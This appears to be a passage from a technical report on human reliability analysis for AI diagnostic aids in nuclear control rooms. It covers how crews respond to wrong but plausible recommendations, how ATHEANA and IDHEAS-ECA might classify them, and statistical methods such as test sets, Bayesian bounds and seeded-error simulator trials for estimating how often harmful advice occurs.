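Most of the medical experiments also ended when the participant gave an answer. Conditions in a reactor keep changing after an operator stops a pump, and falling pressure or a rising sump level may reveal the mistake. The experimental rates are therefore closer to the probability of the initial unsafe action than to the probability that a crew never recovers. How much the later cues would help is uncertain, as the incident at Oconee 3 showed.

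Emergency procedures provide a check that the people in these experiments mostly lacked. A crew following them has to confirm certain readings before stopping injection, whatever an aid recommends. If the aid is wrong but the gauges are working, this check could prevent the mistake. It would be less useful if the aid had already led the crew into the wrong procedure, or if the crew treated the aid's summary as confirmation of the readings.

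Peer checking is the largest unknown, because the main experiments tested people working alone. If each of two operators has a 0.4 chance of accepting a wrong recommendation, the probability that both accept it is 0.16 if they judge it independently, but 0.4 if the second goes along with the first. Two people looking at the same recommendation on the same screen are unlikely to be fully independent. A supervisor may also disregard a correct independent check, as happened at Fort Calhoun.

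People may also behave differently in real work than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians had adopted a chatbot's assessments in actual consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is encouraging, but the trial did not test deliberately wrong advice, and an overall comparison of notes could easily miss a rare harmful influence.

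A simulator experiment could directly test how licensed crews respond to wrong advice. To imitate a reliable aid, researchers could give each crew a long run of correct recommendations followed by a single wrong one, but 20 crews would then yield only 20 observations. If six crews followed the wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of crews that follow it would run from about 12% to 54%. Giving each crew several wrong recommendations would produce more data, but after the first one or two the crews might no longer trust the aid.

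## Is a plausible wrong recommendation the same hazard as a false indication?

An analyst who includes wrong machine advice in a risk model has to decide how to classify it. The simplest option is to treat a wrong recommendation as another misleading indication and apply ATHEANA and IDHEAS-ECA unchanged. The analyst could also treat it as a misleading indication made worse by factors the methods already list, such as operators being unable to see how the system works or being poorly trained in how it fails. A wrong recommendation could also differ so much from a misleading indication that analysts need factors neither method has.

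For the same wrong diagnosis in the same accident, an IDHEAS-ECA analyst could argue for starting values that differ by a factor of 300, depending on the choice.

### The case for changing nothing

The NRC's definition of an error-forcing context does not depend on where the crew's false belief came from. If an aid displays "pressurizer nearly full" and the crew stops injection, the crew is acting sensibly on what it believes, which is the situation ATHEANA analysts look for. The context also does not have to guarantee the action, which fits the experiments in which many people, but not all, followed wrong advice.

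The ATHEANA search needs only small adjustments. A team can still start from the unsafe action and ask what would prompt it, and a wrong diagnosis from an aid is a possible answer. But the questions about false indications cover only readings. When the sensors are working, the readings are all correct, so a team that relies on those questions alone will overlook the aid.

The NRC in effect already treats wrong machine advice as misleading information, because its data for that category include the experiments on pilots with an icing aid. The NRC also calls IDHEAS-ECA "technology neutral" and includes digital control rooms in the method's scope.

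However, the NRC describes the information factor as concerned with "cues and instrumentation readings", which may not cover an aid's diagnosis. A diagnosis is not a reading, and analysts could reasonably disagree about whether it is a cue. So even those who want to change nothing need an agreed rule that an aid's output counts as information.

### How a conclusion differs from a reading

In the NRC's account, people understand a situation by selecting data, choosing a mental model, fitting the data to it, and then checking and revising the result. A false level reading makes one input wrong, but the crew still works through these steps itself. A diagnostic aid does the first three steps for the crew and leaves it only the checking. An aid can also be wrong in ways that a gauge can't, for example by fitting accurate data to the wrong kind of accident.

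A gauge is one input among many, so a crew can check a false reading against the others. The crew at Three Mile Island still overlooked the loss of coolant despite what the NRC calls "numerous symptoms", but the evidence remained available to people who arrived later. A crew that works from an aid's summary may not look at the separate readings. Whether this happens depends on the display, and Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that AI diagnostic models perform strongly but that there has been only limited discussion of how to present their results to operators.

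The causes of failure differ too. A gauge may be wrong because its calibration has drifted or a technician left a valve closed. Such faults usually have little to do with the accident that follows, although heat and steam from an accident can cause some of them. A machine-learning aid is most likely to be wrong in plant states that its training examples covered poorly. These tend to be unusual states. Operators have had little practice in them and the procedures may not fit, so this may also be when the crew is least able to recognize bad advice.

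Operators have more ways to check a wrong recommendation than a false indication. If only the diagnosis is wrong, all the gauges in the room are accurate and some will contradict it. But checking the diagnosis against the gauges takes more effort than comparing two readings. An operator can see at a glance that readings of 55% and 10% don't match. To reject "leaking spray valve" in favor of "small coolant leak", the operator has to work out how each fault would affect several readings, which is the work the aid was meant to save.

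If the aid and the gauge share a sensor, their agreement means nothing. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a gauge is false, and an aid then outputs a diagnosis consistent with the gauge. If the aid is right 95% of the time and uses separate sensors, the chance that the gauge is false falls to:

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.006

If the aid takes its level from the same gauge and always agrees with it, the chance that the reading is wrong stays at 0.1. An operator who mistakes this aid for an independent one will underestimate that chance by a factor of about 17. Ordinary displays can cause the same problem, as when the normal top-up flow seemed to confirm the stuck pressurizer gauge.

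An aid can also supply reasons for its diagnosis. The crew at Crystal River had to find its own explanation for the falling pressure, and the steady water level never fitted that explanation. An aid could display the readings that support its diagnosis and explain away those that don't, for example by attributing them to a faulty sensor. The explanation may be as wrong as the diagnosis, but it leaves the crew with no unexplained reading to make them reconsider.

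Some broken gauges are easy to spot because the reading jumps about or goes off the scale, while a wrong diagnosis from an aid usually looks just like a right one. The difference is only one of degree, since a gauge stuck at 55% also looks normal. Designers can program an aid to warn the crew when the readings are unlike its training examples, but the warning may not appear when the crew needs it.

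A wrong diagnosis from a program could make recovery more or less likely than a stuck gauge would. With a stuck gauge, later evidence such as a rising sump level comes from other sensors. With a wrong diagnosis, the crew may see that evidence alongside the same diagnosis, refreshed every few seconds and apparently confirmed each time. Recovery then depends partly on the same context as the original mistake, which makes it less likely. But if the program uses only current readings, its diagnosis may change to the correct one as the accident develops, which would give the crew a conspicuous reason to reconsider.

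### One leak worked both ways

In the stuck-gauge example, a slow leak has lowered the level to 10%, but the main gauge still reads 55%, so the crew blames a heater or spray valve and stops injection.

Suppose the same leak occurs with healthy sensors. The top-up pump adds water but can't keep up, and both level gauges read 10%. The plant has a diagnostic aid that was trained on few examples of leaks this slow and does not receive the back-panel reading. It displays "spray valve leaking, main level sensor reading low", estimates the true level at 55%, and recommends stopping injection before the pressurizer overfills. An operator stops injection.

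The crew's false belief, the unsafe action and the HFE in the risk model are the same in both versions. But ATHEANA analysts would probably judge the contexts differently. With the stuck gauge, all the written conditions for stopping injection appear to hold, whereas with the wrong diagnosis, the gauge shows that the level condition does not hold, so the crew has to accept the aid's estimate instead to stop injection. ATHEANA's value of 0.5 for a compelling context would therefore not apply as long as the crew looks at the gauges.

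Some control rooms have computerized procedures, which can read plant data and show whether each condition holds. If the software were designed to use the aid's estimate as the level, it would show the condition as met, and the context would become about as compelling as the stuck gauge.

In IDHEAS-ECA, the two versions differ in which failure modes and factors apply:

| | Stuck gauge | Healthy gauges, wrong diagnosis |
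|---|---|---|
| Detection | Succeeds, because the crew correctly reads 55% | Fails if the crew uses the aid's estimate and never reads a gauge |
| Understanding | Fails when the crew believes the reading | Fails if the crew sees 10% but accepts that the sensor is faulty |
| Decisionmaking | Sound, given what the crew believes | Fails if the crew recognizes the leak but follows the recommendation anyway |
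| Action execution | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reliability of information | Key information is misleading | Misleading, conflicting or sound, depending on how the analyst treats the aid's output |
| System transparency | The crew may not know that the gauge and the top-up controller share a sensor | The crew can't see how the aid reached its diagnosis or when it is likely to fail |
| Guidance to seek confirmation | Should tell the crew to compare the two gauges | Should also tell the crew what to do when the aid and the gauges disagree |
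| Training | Should cover how gauges fail | Should also cover how the aid fails |

The stuck gauge leads to the mistake by one route, but the wrong diagnosis can lead to it by three, and each route needs a different remedy. Keeping the gauges next to the aid's output would help a crew that would otherwise not look at them. A second gauge would help a crew that wrongly suspects the first. A rule that the procedure overrides the aid would help a crew that understands the situation but is inclined to follow the recommendation.

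The starting value for failed understanding depends on how the analyst describes the problem. It is 0.3 if the aid's output is misleading key information, 0.1 if the crew faces conflicting cues, and 0.05 if key pieces of information conflict. It falls to the minimum of 0.001 if the analyst counts only instrument readings, which are all correct. "Conflicting" seems the better description when the crew can see the aid's estimate and the gauge side by side, while "misleading" fits better when the estimate is the only level on the screen.

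A crew that could see a gauge but never looks at it is harder to analyze. If the analyst treats this as failed detection, the information factor does not apply. The procedure already prompts the crew to check the level, so the analyst could start from the minimum of 0.0001. Multiplying by the weight of 14 for poor training on how information sources fail gives 0.0014. That is far below the 0.05 for a crew that looks at the gauge and finds it conflicts with the aid. The crew that checks less should not get the lower error probability. An analyst could avoid this result by deciding that nothing really prompted the crew to look, which raises the starting value to 0.05 and the result to 0.7, but the answer then depends almost entirely on that one judgment.

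### When the aid is right and the gauge is wrong

Aids can also correct the mistakes that ATHEANA was designed to find. Suppose the main gauge is stuck at 55%, but the aid compares the falling pressure with the flows of water in and out of the system and displays "main level sensor faulty, small leak, continue injection". A crew that follows this advice avoids the accident. Reviews mostly emphasize this kind of benefit. Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, in *The Role of AI in Detecting and Mitigating Human Errors*, conclude that AI can help with human error in safety-critical industries. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, also present AI mainly as a way to detect and reduce errors, although they call the opacity of algorithms a persistent limitation.

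The crew's difficulty is that the correct advice and the wrong advice look almost the same:

| | Main gauge | Back-panel gauge | Aid's output about the main gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck gauge, correct aid | 55% | 10% | Faulty |
| Healthy gauges, wrong aid | 10% | 10% | Faulty |

A crew would make the mistake in the first case if it always believed the main gauge, and in the second if it always believed the aid. Comparing the two gauges works in both cases because they disagree only when one of them is faulty, though it would not work if both had the same fault. Still, the same instruction is the most useful one for dealing with either a false gauge or a false diagnosis, which is a point in favor of using existing factors for both.

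A risk model that includes the failures an aid causes but not those it prevents will be biased against the aid. In the earlier calculation, the stuck gauge led to an uncorrected failure in 6 of every 100,000 small leaks, and other causes led to about 10 more. Suppose, for illustration, that an aid prevents nine-tenths of these failures, and that one in ten wrong recommendations to stop injection leads to an uncorrected failure. The aid would then reduce overall risk only if it wrongly recommended stopping injection in fewer than about one in 700 small leaks. If it prevented nine-tenths of the stuck-gauge failures but none of the others, the limit would be about one in 1,850.

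The benefit also depends on where the aid gets its data. An aid that took the level from the stuck gauge could confirm the false reading instead of exposing it.

### Using the factors that already exist

Human reliability specialists have only begun to discuss how to classify AI advice. The clearest position is in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, by Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024). They think analysts could partly account for AI using the factors most methods have for the human-machine interface, task complexity and training. SPAR-H, for example, already counts inadequate software under its interface factor. They also mention teamwork factors, in case people come to treat an AI system more like a person than software, a possibility they considered close to science fiction in 2024.

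Skogstad and colleagues consider this approach limited because nobody set the existing values with AI in mind. They would ideally create new task types and context factors for AI, so they treat the existing factors as usable but second best.

Several IDHEAS-ECA attributes describe wrong advice well, including opaque systems, hidden failure modes, and a lack of guidance or training on seeking confirmation. Another is stopping critical data collection too early in a diagnosis because of poor training on how systems fail. A crew could easily stop too early when an aid gives an answer before they have finished looking.

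However, adding these attributes to the starting value of 0.3 may count the same difficulty twice. Part of the evidence for 0.3 comes from pilots who had little way of telling when their icing aid was wrong, so their error rates already reflect its hidden failures. An analyst who starts from 0.3 and adds weights for opacity and hidden failure modes would triple the result. Starting from 0.05 for conflicting information would reduce the risk of double counting, but only if the crew can see the conflict.

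IDHEAS-ECA's attributes also leave a gap, because the one for an unclear division of work between people and automation, which has a weight of 9, applies only to action execution. In the example, an operator might assume that the aid has already checked the level, while the aid's designers assumed that the operator would. That confusion affects detection and understanding, for which the attribute has no value.

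Skogstad and colleagues also note that reliance on an aid can grow over time. A crew that carefully checks an aid in its first year may hardly check it in its fifth, even though the plant still counts on the crew to catch errors. Experience with reliable gauges can have a similar effect, but if an aid keeps learning in use, its errors can also change, and the original analysis soon becomes outdated. A plant could avoid this by keeping the software fixed and repeating the analysis for each new version. Dealing with growing reliance would require watching crews in the simulator from time to time.

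They find it much easier to include AI when investigating an incident that has already happened, because the investigators know what the system did. That does not help an analyst who has to predict what a new aid will do.

### The case for new attributes

The NRC expects that future applications of IDHEAS-ECA, such as cybersecurity, may need more detailed failure modes or attributes than it currently lists, and the general methodology includes guidance on adding them. An analyst could therefore add attributes for AI advice and still use the method.

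*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the evidence this would take. The researchers studied 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025, focusing on cases where a procedure assumes one thing about a display and the operator sees another. Just over 42% of the events had interface problems, and in those the odds of a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high. They argue for a new combined factor because existing methods rate interfaces and procedures separately.

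Their data can't show how often such problems occur without leading to a reported event, and they do not claim that the association is a general causal effect. The factor they propose is also not about AI advice. But the study used real events, and no comparable collection of events appears to exist for wrong advice in control rooms.

Without data, a new attribute for AI advice would probably get one of the NRC's placeholder weights. A weight of 1.1 would raise a probability of 0.05 only to 0.055. The analysis would appear to account for the advice, but its result would hardly change.

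Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, warn that greater automation can move operators' work into conditions for which IDHEAS has few data. To study how sparse data affect the uncertainty, they built a simplified version of the IDHEAS-ECA equations and an artificial set of 21 results. They first assumed that each weight was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 5, then updated that assumption with the artificial results. In three test cases, the 95th percentile of the HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They found that this ratio could reach 5 to 10 when a condition had fewer than three results. Weights with no data kept the range first assumed.

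The uncertainty for AI advice could be larger than this. Some of the IDHEAS-ECA weights most relevant to misleading information are 10 or more, and one is 30. If a weight could lie anywhere from 1 to 5, its 95th percentile is 4 times its 5th, but if the range is 1 to 30, the ratio is about 12.

Most differences between a reading and a conclusion don't require a new attribute. Analysts can handle a shared sensor by tracing the aid's inputs in the risk model, and an aid that fails in unusual accidents by modeling those accidents as separate events. Existing attributes cover opacity and missing guidance, if analysts avoid counting them twice. An aid that keeps displaying the same wrong answer affects the recovery factor, which analysts already have to judge case by case.

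IDHEAS-ECA still has no good place for two features. One is how much operators use the aid's output instead of the readings, which led to the implausibly low result for a crew that never looks at the gauge. The other is uncertainty about who is responsible for checking the diagnosis. A new attribute could cover each. Otherwise, a wrong recommendation seems to be the same kind of hazard as a misleading indication, if analysts agree to count the aid's output as information.

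A simulator experiment could test this conclusion by giving some crews a leak with the stuck gauge and others the same leak with working gauges and the wrong diagnosis. Similar failure rates would support using the same values for both, while a large difference would show that analysts need separate values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 60%, researchers would need about 42 crews in each group, far more than a single plant has.

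## How could the frequency of harmful wrong recommendations be estimated?

A PRA needs to know how often a decision aid will mislead a crew, as well as how often the crew will then fail. An analyst can build up the frequency from five terms, much as in ATHEANA's formula:

F = f × P(C) × P(W | C) × P(A | C, W) × P(N | C, W, A)

The table explains the terms and gives each an illustrative value:

| Term | Meaning | Example | Value |
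|---|---|---|---|
| f | Frequency of the initiating event | Coolant pressure falls unexpectedly | 0.1 per year |
| P(C) | Share of those events with a given plant condition | The cause is a slow leak, a type with few examples in the aid's training | 0.05 |
| P(W \| C) | Probability that the aid is wrong and its output is plausible | The aid blames the spray valve and recommends stopping injection | 0.1 |
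| P(A \| C, W) | Probability that the crew acts on the output | An operator switches off the pumps | 0.3 |
| P(N \| C, W, A) | Probability of no recovery | Nobody restarts the pumps in time | 0.2 |

The product is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000 per year for one reactor. This is the frequency of the HFE, and the rest of the PRA model determines how often it leads to core damage. The 0.3 is IDHEAS-ECA's value for misleading information.

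Plants already estimate the first two terms for their PRAs, although they may have to divide events into finer groups. The first term can also change if the plant uses AI elsewhere. In a joint paper on AI, the American and Canadian regulators and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) describe a program that reduces turbine maintenance and so causes more reactor shutdowns.

### Why the average error rate is the wrong number

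A developer usually reports an aid's average error rate over a large set of test cases. If that rate is 0.01, an analyst who uses it for the third term gets 3 in a million per year, a tenth of the earlier result.

Both figures can describe the same aid. If it is wrong in 10% of slow leaks and 0.53% of all other events, its average error rate is:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0053 = 0.01

The crew's performance probably varies in the same direction. Suppose that in the more familiar events a crew follows wrong advice with probability 0.1 and then fails to recover with probability 0.02. Those events contribute only about 1 in a million per year, although they make up 95% of all events. Nearly all the harmful cases come from the slow leaks, where the aid is more often wrong and the crew is less able to notice. An analyst who averages the three probabilities separately and then multiplies them will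 miss this link and again get about a tenth of the true frequency.

A fault diagnosis program's average accuracy may not show how often it is wrong in a particular operating condition. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026), nine methods were all at least 99.9% accurate in one easy condition, but their overall averages ranged from about 82% to 92%. Their stated confidence was also less reliable across a group of conditions, where it differed from their accuracy by about 6 to 12 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.4 points in the easy condition.

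Developers of nuclear accident models often don't report accuracy by scenario, which an analyst would need. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) concerns machine-learning models that imitate slow simulations of severe accidents, partly so that operators could use the predictions in real time. It notes that researchers still evaluate such models mainly by overall accuracy and rarely show for which scenarios the predictions hold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues more generally that a reliable system must fail predictably as well as perform well, and cites nuclear PRA as a field that models failure modes explicitly.

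### Building the test set

To estimate an average error rate, testers need an operational profile, a list of the situations the aid will face and how often each will occur. They then draw simulator cases in those proportions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testing without this profile may do little to improve reliability in use, because the effort goes into finding failures that are unrealistic or very rare.

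A test set that follows the profile will contain few unusual cases. Of 1,000 cases, only about 50 would be slow leaks. If the aid got five of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in slow leaks would run from about 3% to 22%. Testing 500 slow leaks separately and finding 50 errors would narrow the interval to 7.5% to 13%. The testers can still calculate the aid's average error rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of real events.

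Separate testing works only for conditions that somebody has thought of. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) explains that, for industrial machines, a program that chooses among known faults cannot give the right answer when the fault is new. Testers could therefore search for failures the way an ATHEANA team searches for misleading contexts. They would start from a harmful recommendation, such as stopping injection during a leak, and look for plant conditions that might produce it. They could make the leak smaller or slower, start it during maintenance, or combine it with a failed sensor. A computer can run thousands of these variations and record which ones produce the harmful recommendation.

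Testers can't use the proportion of failures found in such a search as an error rate, because they chose the cases to make the aid fail. If they find 30 failures in 1,000 attempts, they still have to work out how often the conditions that caused those failures occur. Suppose the aid fails for leaks within a narrow range of sizes, and 4% of leaks fall in that range. The 4% goes into the second term, and the error rate within the range goes into the third.

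The boundaries of a failure region may be hard to find. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, explains that testers of ordinary software can concentrate on boundary values because they understand how the program behaves between them. AI programs can have defects far from any expected boundary. If an AI program answers correctly at leak rates of 5 and 10 liters per minute, testers can't assume that its answer at 7 is also correct.

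### Sensor faults that mislead both the aid and the crew

An aid that takes its level reading from a stuck gauge will often be wrong when the gauge is wrong. The analyst should treat this case as a separate plant condition because a single fault affects the third, fourth and fifth terms together.

Suppose that in slow leaks the level sensor is stuck with probability 0.003, the value used earlier for a sensor left isolated after maintenance. With a stuck sensor, the aid is wrong with probability 0.9, the crew follows it with probability 0.8, and recovery fails with probability 0.4. With a healthy sensor the values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. The two contributions are:

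0.003 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.00086

0.997 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0060

The stuck sensor accounts for about an eighth of the total, although it is present in only 0.3% of slow leaks. An analyst who included it only in the aid's error rate would raise that rate from 0.1 to 0.102 and conclude that the sensor hardly mattered.

### Which wrong outputs are plausible?

Some wrong recommendations are harmless because no crew would believe them. If an aid diagnosed a burst steam pipe while the steam pressure was normal, most operators would ignore it. Adelard describes the opposite case, a wrong but highly plausible output, as showing no distinguishable symptom when somebody checks it.

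To separate the two kinds, researchers could show experienced operators a mixture of right and wrong outputs, each with the panel readings from that moment. The operators would not know which outputs were wrong, or how many. They would say whether they would accept each one and what they would check first. If the aid is wrong in 20% of slow leaks and the operators accept half of those wrong outputs, the third term is 0.1. The correct outputs are needed because an operator who rejects everything would otherwise appear very good at spotting errors.

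If the analyst counts only wrong recommendations rated plausible, the fourth term must be the probability that the crew follows a plausible wrong recommendation. Suppose half of the wrong recommendations in a simulator study are plausible, and crews follow 15% of all the wrong ones but none of the implausible ones. They then follow 30% of the plausible ones. The analyst can use 0.2 × 0.15 for all wrong recommendations or 0.1 × 0.3 for the plausible ones, and both give 0.03. Using 0.1 × 0.15 would credit the crew twice for rejecting implausible recommendations.

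The aid's own confidence score can't replace this work, and Adelard advises against basing reliability calculations on it. A low score may still be a useful warning, but testers would have to measure how often it appears when the aid is wrong.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

For conditions in which the aid seldom fails, testers may run many cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

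p ≈ 3 / n

To show that an aid is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers therefore need about 3,000 clean tests. A single error in 3,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. The table gives the number of clean tests for other targets:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
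| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that the reliability targets at Sizewell B, a British reactor, were 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the hardwired secondary system. Bye puts the failure rates required in nuclear process control at around 1 in a million. A diagnostic aid may not have to be that reliable if operators and procedures can catch its mistakes, but the plant's safety then depends on the last two terms of the calculation.

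The aid also has to be tested on cases that were not used to develop it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already adjusted a system so that it will pass. A developer who corrects each error and reruns the same cases will eventually get a result with no errors, but that result will be weak evidence of how the aid performs on other cases.

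### A Bayesian version

In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor starts with a prior probability distribution for the error rate and updates it with the test results. The prior is often a beta distribution. If it is Beta(a, b), then k errors in n independent tests change it to Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

With a prior of Beta(1, 1,000), the assessor is 63% confident before testing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 2,000 clean tests the distribution is Beta(1, 3,000), and the confidence is:

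1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95

The prior is equivalent to 1,000 clean tests. That may be reasonable if the assessor has good evidence from a similar aid, but without such evidence the assessor has in effect assumed a third of the answer.

Priors that look neutral can also affect the result. After 3,000 tests with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.001 with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate as equally likely, and 0.00064 with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that both priors can be dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures, because they add unjustified assumptions. It favors a conservative Bayesian method, in which the assessor states only the beliefs the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000", and the method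 finds the least favorable prior consistent with them.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) extends a related idea to language models, using ranges of probabilities instead of single values.

### When clean tests prove less than they seem to

The calculations above assume that each test gives independent information. Suppose testers run 30 accident scenarios with 100 small variations of each. If the aid always gets all 100 versions of a scenario right or all 100 wrong, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 0.1 instead of 0.001. Repeating an identical case adds no information if the program always gives the same output for the same input.

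Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor is slightly unsure that tests are independent. In their examples, the assessor gave a 5% probability to positive correlation, which makes successes cluster. As tests without failures accumulated, conservative confidence in the software rose and then fell toward zero.

In a simplified example, an assessor believes there is a 90% chance that an aid is good, with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad, with an error rate of 1 in 100. If it is bad, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the test set omits the conditions in which it fails.

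| Clean tests | Confidence that the aid is good, ignoring the possible gap in the tests | Confidence allowing for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 55% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.8% |

Even a good aid should make about five errors in 50,000 tests. If none appear, the assessor has to give more weight to the possibility that the tests can't detect them. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that this problem is much smaller if the software might have no faults. It is reasonable to hope that a short, simple program has none, but hardly a machine-learning aid, since Adelard expects AI components to fail sometimes. Before running more tests of the same kind, testers could run the existing ones on a deliberately weakened version of the aid. If that version also passes, the tests are missing errors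 they should detect.

Simulator error causes a similar problem. Testers often train the aid on one part of a data set and test it on the other. According to Adelard, this shows that the aid fits the data but can't reveal a flaw that both parts share. If the simulator mixes steam and water too evenly, the aid will learn that behavior and the tests will count it as correct. Suppose 2% of real accidents develop in ways that the simulator does not reproduce, and the aid is wrong in a tenth of them. Its real error rate is then at least 0.002, twice the bound that 3,000 simulator tests without an error appear to establish.

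Real accident data avoid this problem but are scarce, so developers should keep them out of training and use them as a final check on the simulator and the aid together. There will be too few data to estimate the error rate precisely, but even one clear failure could show that the simulator results are too optimistic.

Updates also limit how long test results remain valid. Adelard warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly affect an AI model, and that any change to the training process will probably require complete revalidation. If developers retrain an aid to correct one mistake, they may introduce others elsewhere, so the 3,000 tests have to start again. A plant change can also invalidate the results, even if the software stays the same. After a pilot project on AI in 2023, ONR advised that anyone who transfers an AI system to a new operation should assume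 the existing training data are no longer adequate.

### Trials with seeded errors

To estimate the fourth term, researchers can insert wrong recommendations into simulator exercises and count how many crews act on them. Errors that the aid made in earlier tests are best, because invented errors may be easier or harder to notice. The simulator should reproduce the whole situation, including the normal procedures, displays and crew.

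In each scenario, some crews should get wrong advice, some correct advice and some no advice. Without the last two groups, researchers can't tell whether the wrong advice or the difficulty of the scenario caused a mistake. They can rotate the conditions so that each crew gets wrong advice in one scenario, correct advice in a second and no advice in a third.

The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the number of crews increases, if 30% of them follow the wrong advice:

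| Crews given wrong advice | Crews that follow it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 12% to 54% |
| 40 | 12 | 17% to 47% |
| 80 | 24 | 20% to 41% |
| 320 | 96 | 25% to 35% |

About 80 crews would give an interval of roughly ±10 percentage points, which is probably precise enough for a PRA. If each plant could provide six crews, the trial would need 14 plants. Using 320 crews would halve the width of the interval, but the uncertainty in the other terms would then matter more.

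Several wrong recommendations given to the same crew provide less information than the same number given to different crews, because a crew's responses are correlated. If each crew receives m wrong recommendations and the correlation between its responses is ρ, the effective number of observations is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 crews, four wrong recommendations each and a correlation of 0.5, the 80 observations are equivalent to 32 independent ones. This correction does not account for any loss of trust after the first error, so each crew's response to its first wrong recommendation is the most useful observation.

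Bye suggests something similar, which he calls a "wild idea", for a different purpose. An AI system would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. In a real control room, this would add the hazard that the analyst is trying to measure. In regular simulator training, however, occasional wrong advice could keep operators alert while plants gradually collected data on how often crews follow it.

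### Recovery is harder to measure

Researchers can estimate the fifth term from the same trials if they let each exercise continue after the crew has acted on the advice. But only crews that make the mistake provide data on recovery. If six of 20 crews stop injection and one of the six fails to restart it, the 95% interval for the probability of no recovery runs from 0.4% to 64%. At that rate, researchers would need about 100 crews to observe 30 trying to recover.

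The plant's support center may also correct the mistake, but its second opinion is less independent if its staff use the same software. Adelard similarly points out that identical AI systems can all fail because of one systematic fault. Training each copy on slightly different data may add some diversity, but the effect is unpredictable, and errors in the requirements or the data would still affect every copy.

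### Using expert judgment

Until there are enough trials, analysts will have to rely partly on expert elicitation. A panel like the ones ATHEANA uses could review the aid's actual errors, the displays and any simulator results, then estimate how many crews would follow the advice and how many would recover. The panel should include operators who have used the aid and someone who understands how it fails.

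Analysts can combine such estimates with trial results. Suppose the panel's view corresponds to a prior of Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 0.3 and carries as much weight as results from ten crews. If four of 20 crews then follow the wrong advice, the updated distribution is Beta(7, 23), with a mean of 0.23 and a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.40. The panel should agree on the prior before seeing these results, or the analysts will count the same evidence twice.

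The full calculation will still be uncertain. Suppose the first term could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the second and third by 3, the fourth by 2 and the fifth by 5. If these errors are independent and roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 11. With an estimate of 3 in 100,000 per year, the true frequency could then be from about 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000 per year.

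The calculation can also show which data are most worth collecting. If the uncertainty in recovery were reduced from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, the overall uncertainty would fall from a factor of 11 to a factor of 7. Knowing the frequency of the initiating event exactly would reduce it only to a factor of about 10. Radziszewski and Sakurahara used a more formal sensitivity analysis for the same purpose in their simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA. In one of their cases, the largest source of uncertainty was a weight for which they had no data.

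### When does an aid do more harm than good?

A plant's managers also need to know whether operators would make fewer mistakes without the aid. Let u be the crew's error probability with no aid, r the probability with right advice and w the probability with wrong advice. If the aid is wrong in a fraction q of cases, the crew's overall error probability is (1 − q)r + qw. The aid breaks even when this equals u:

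q = (u − r) / (w − r)

With u = 0.02, r = 0.005 and w = 0.3, the break-even error rate is:

0.015 / 0.295 = 0.051

So the aid does more harm than good if it is wrong more than about 5% of the time. The result is sensitive to how people respond:

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Wrong advice leads to error with probability 0.05 | 33% |
| Wrong advice leads to error with probability 0.7 | 2.2% |
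| Right advice reduces errors only to 0.015 | 1.8% |

An aid that hardly helps when it is right has to be very reliable, because it has little benefit to offset its mistakes. Making wrong advice easier to detect can be as valuable as making it rarer.

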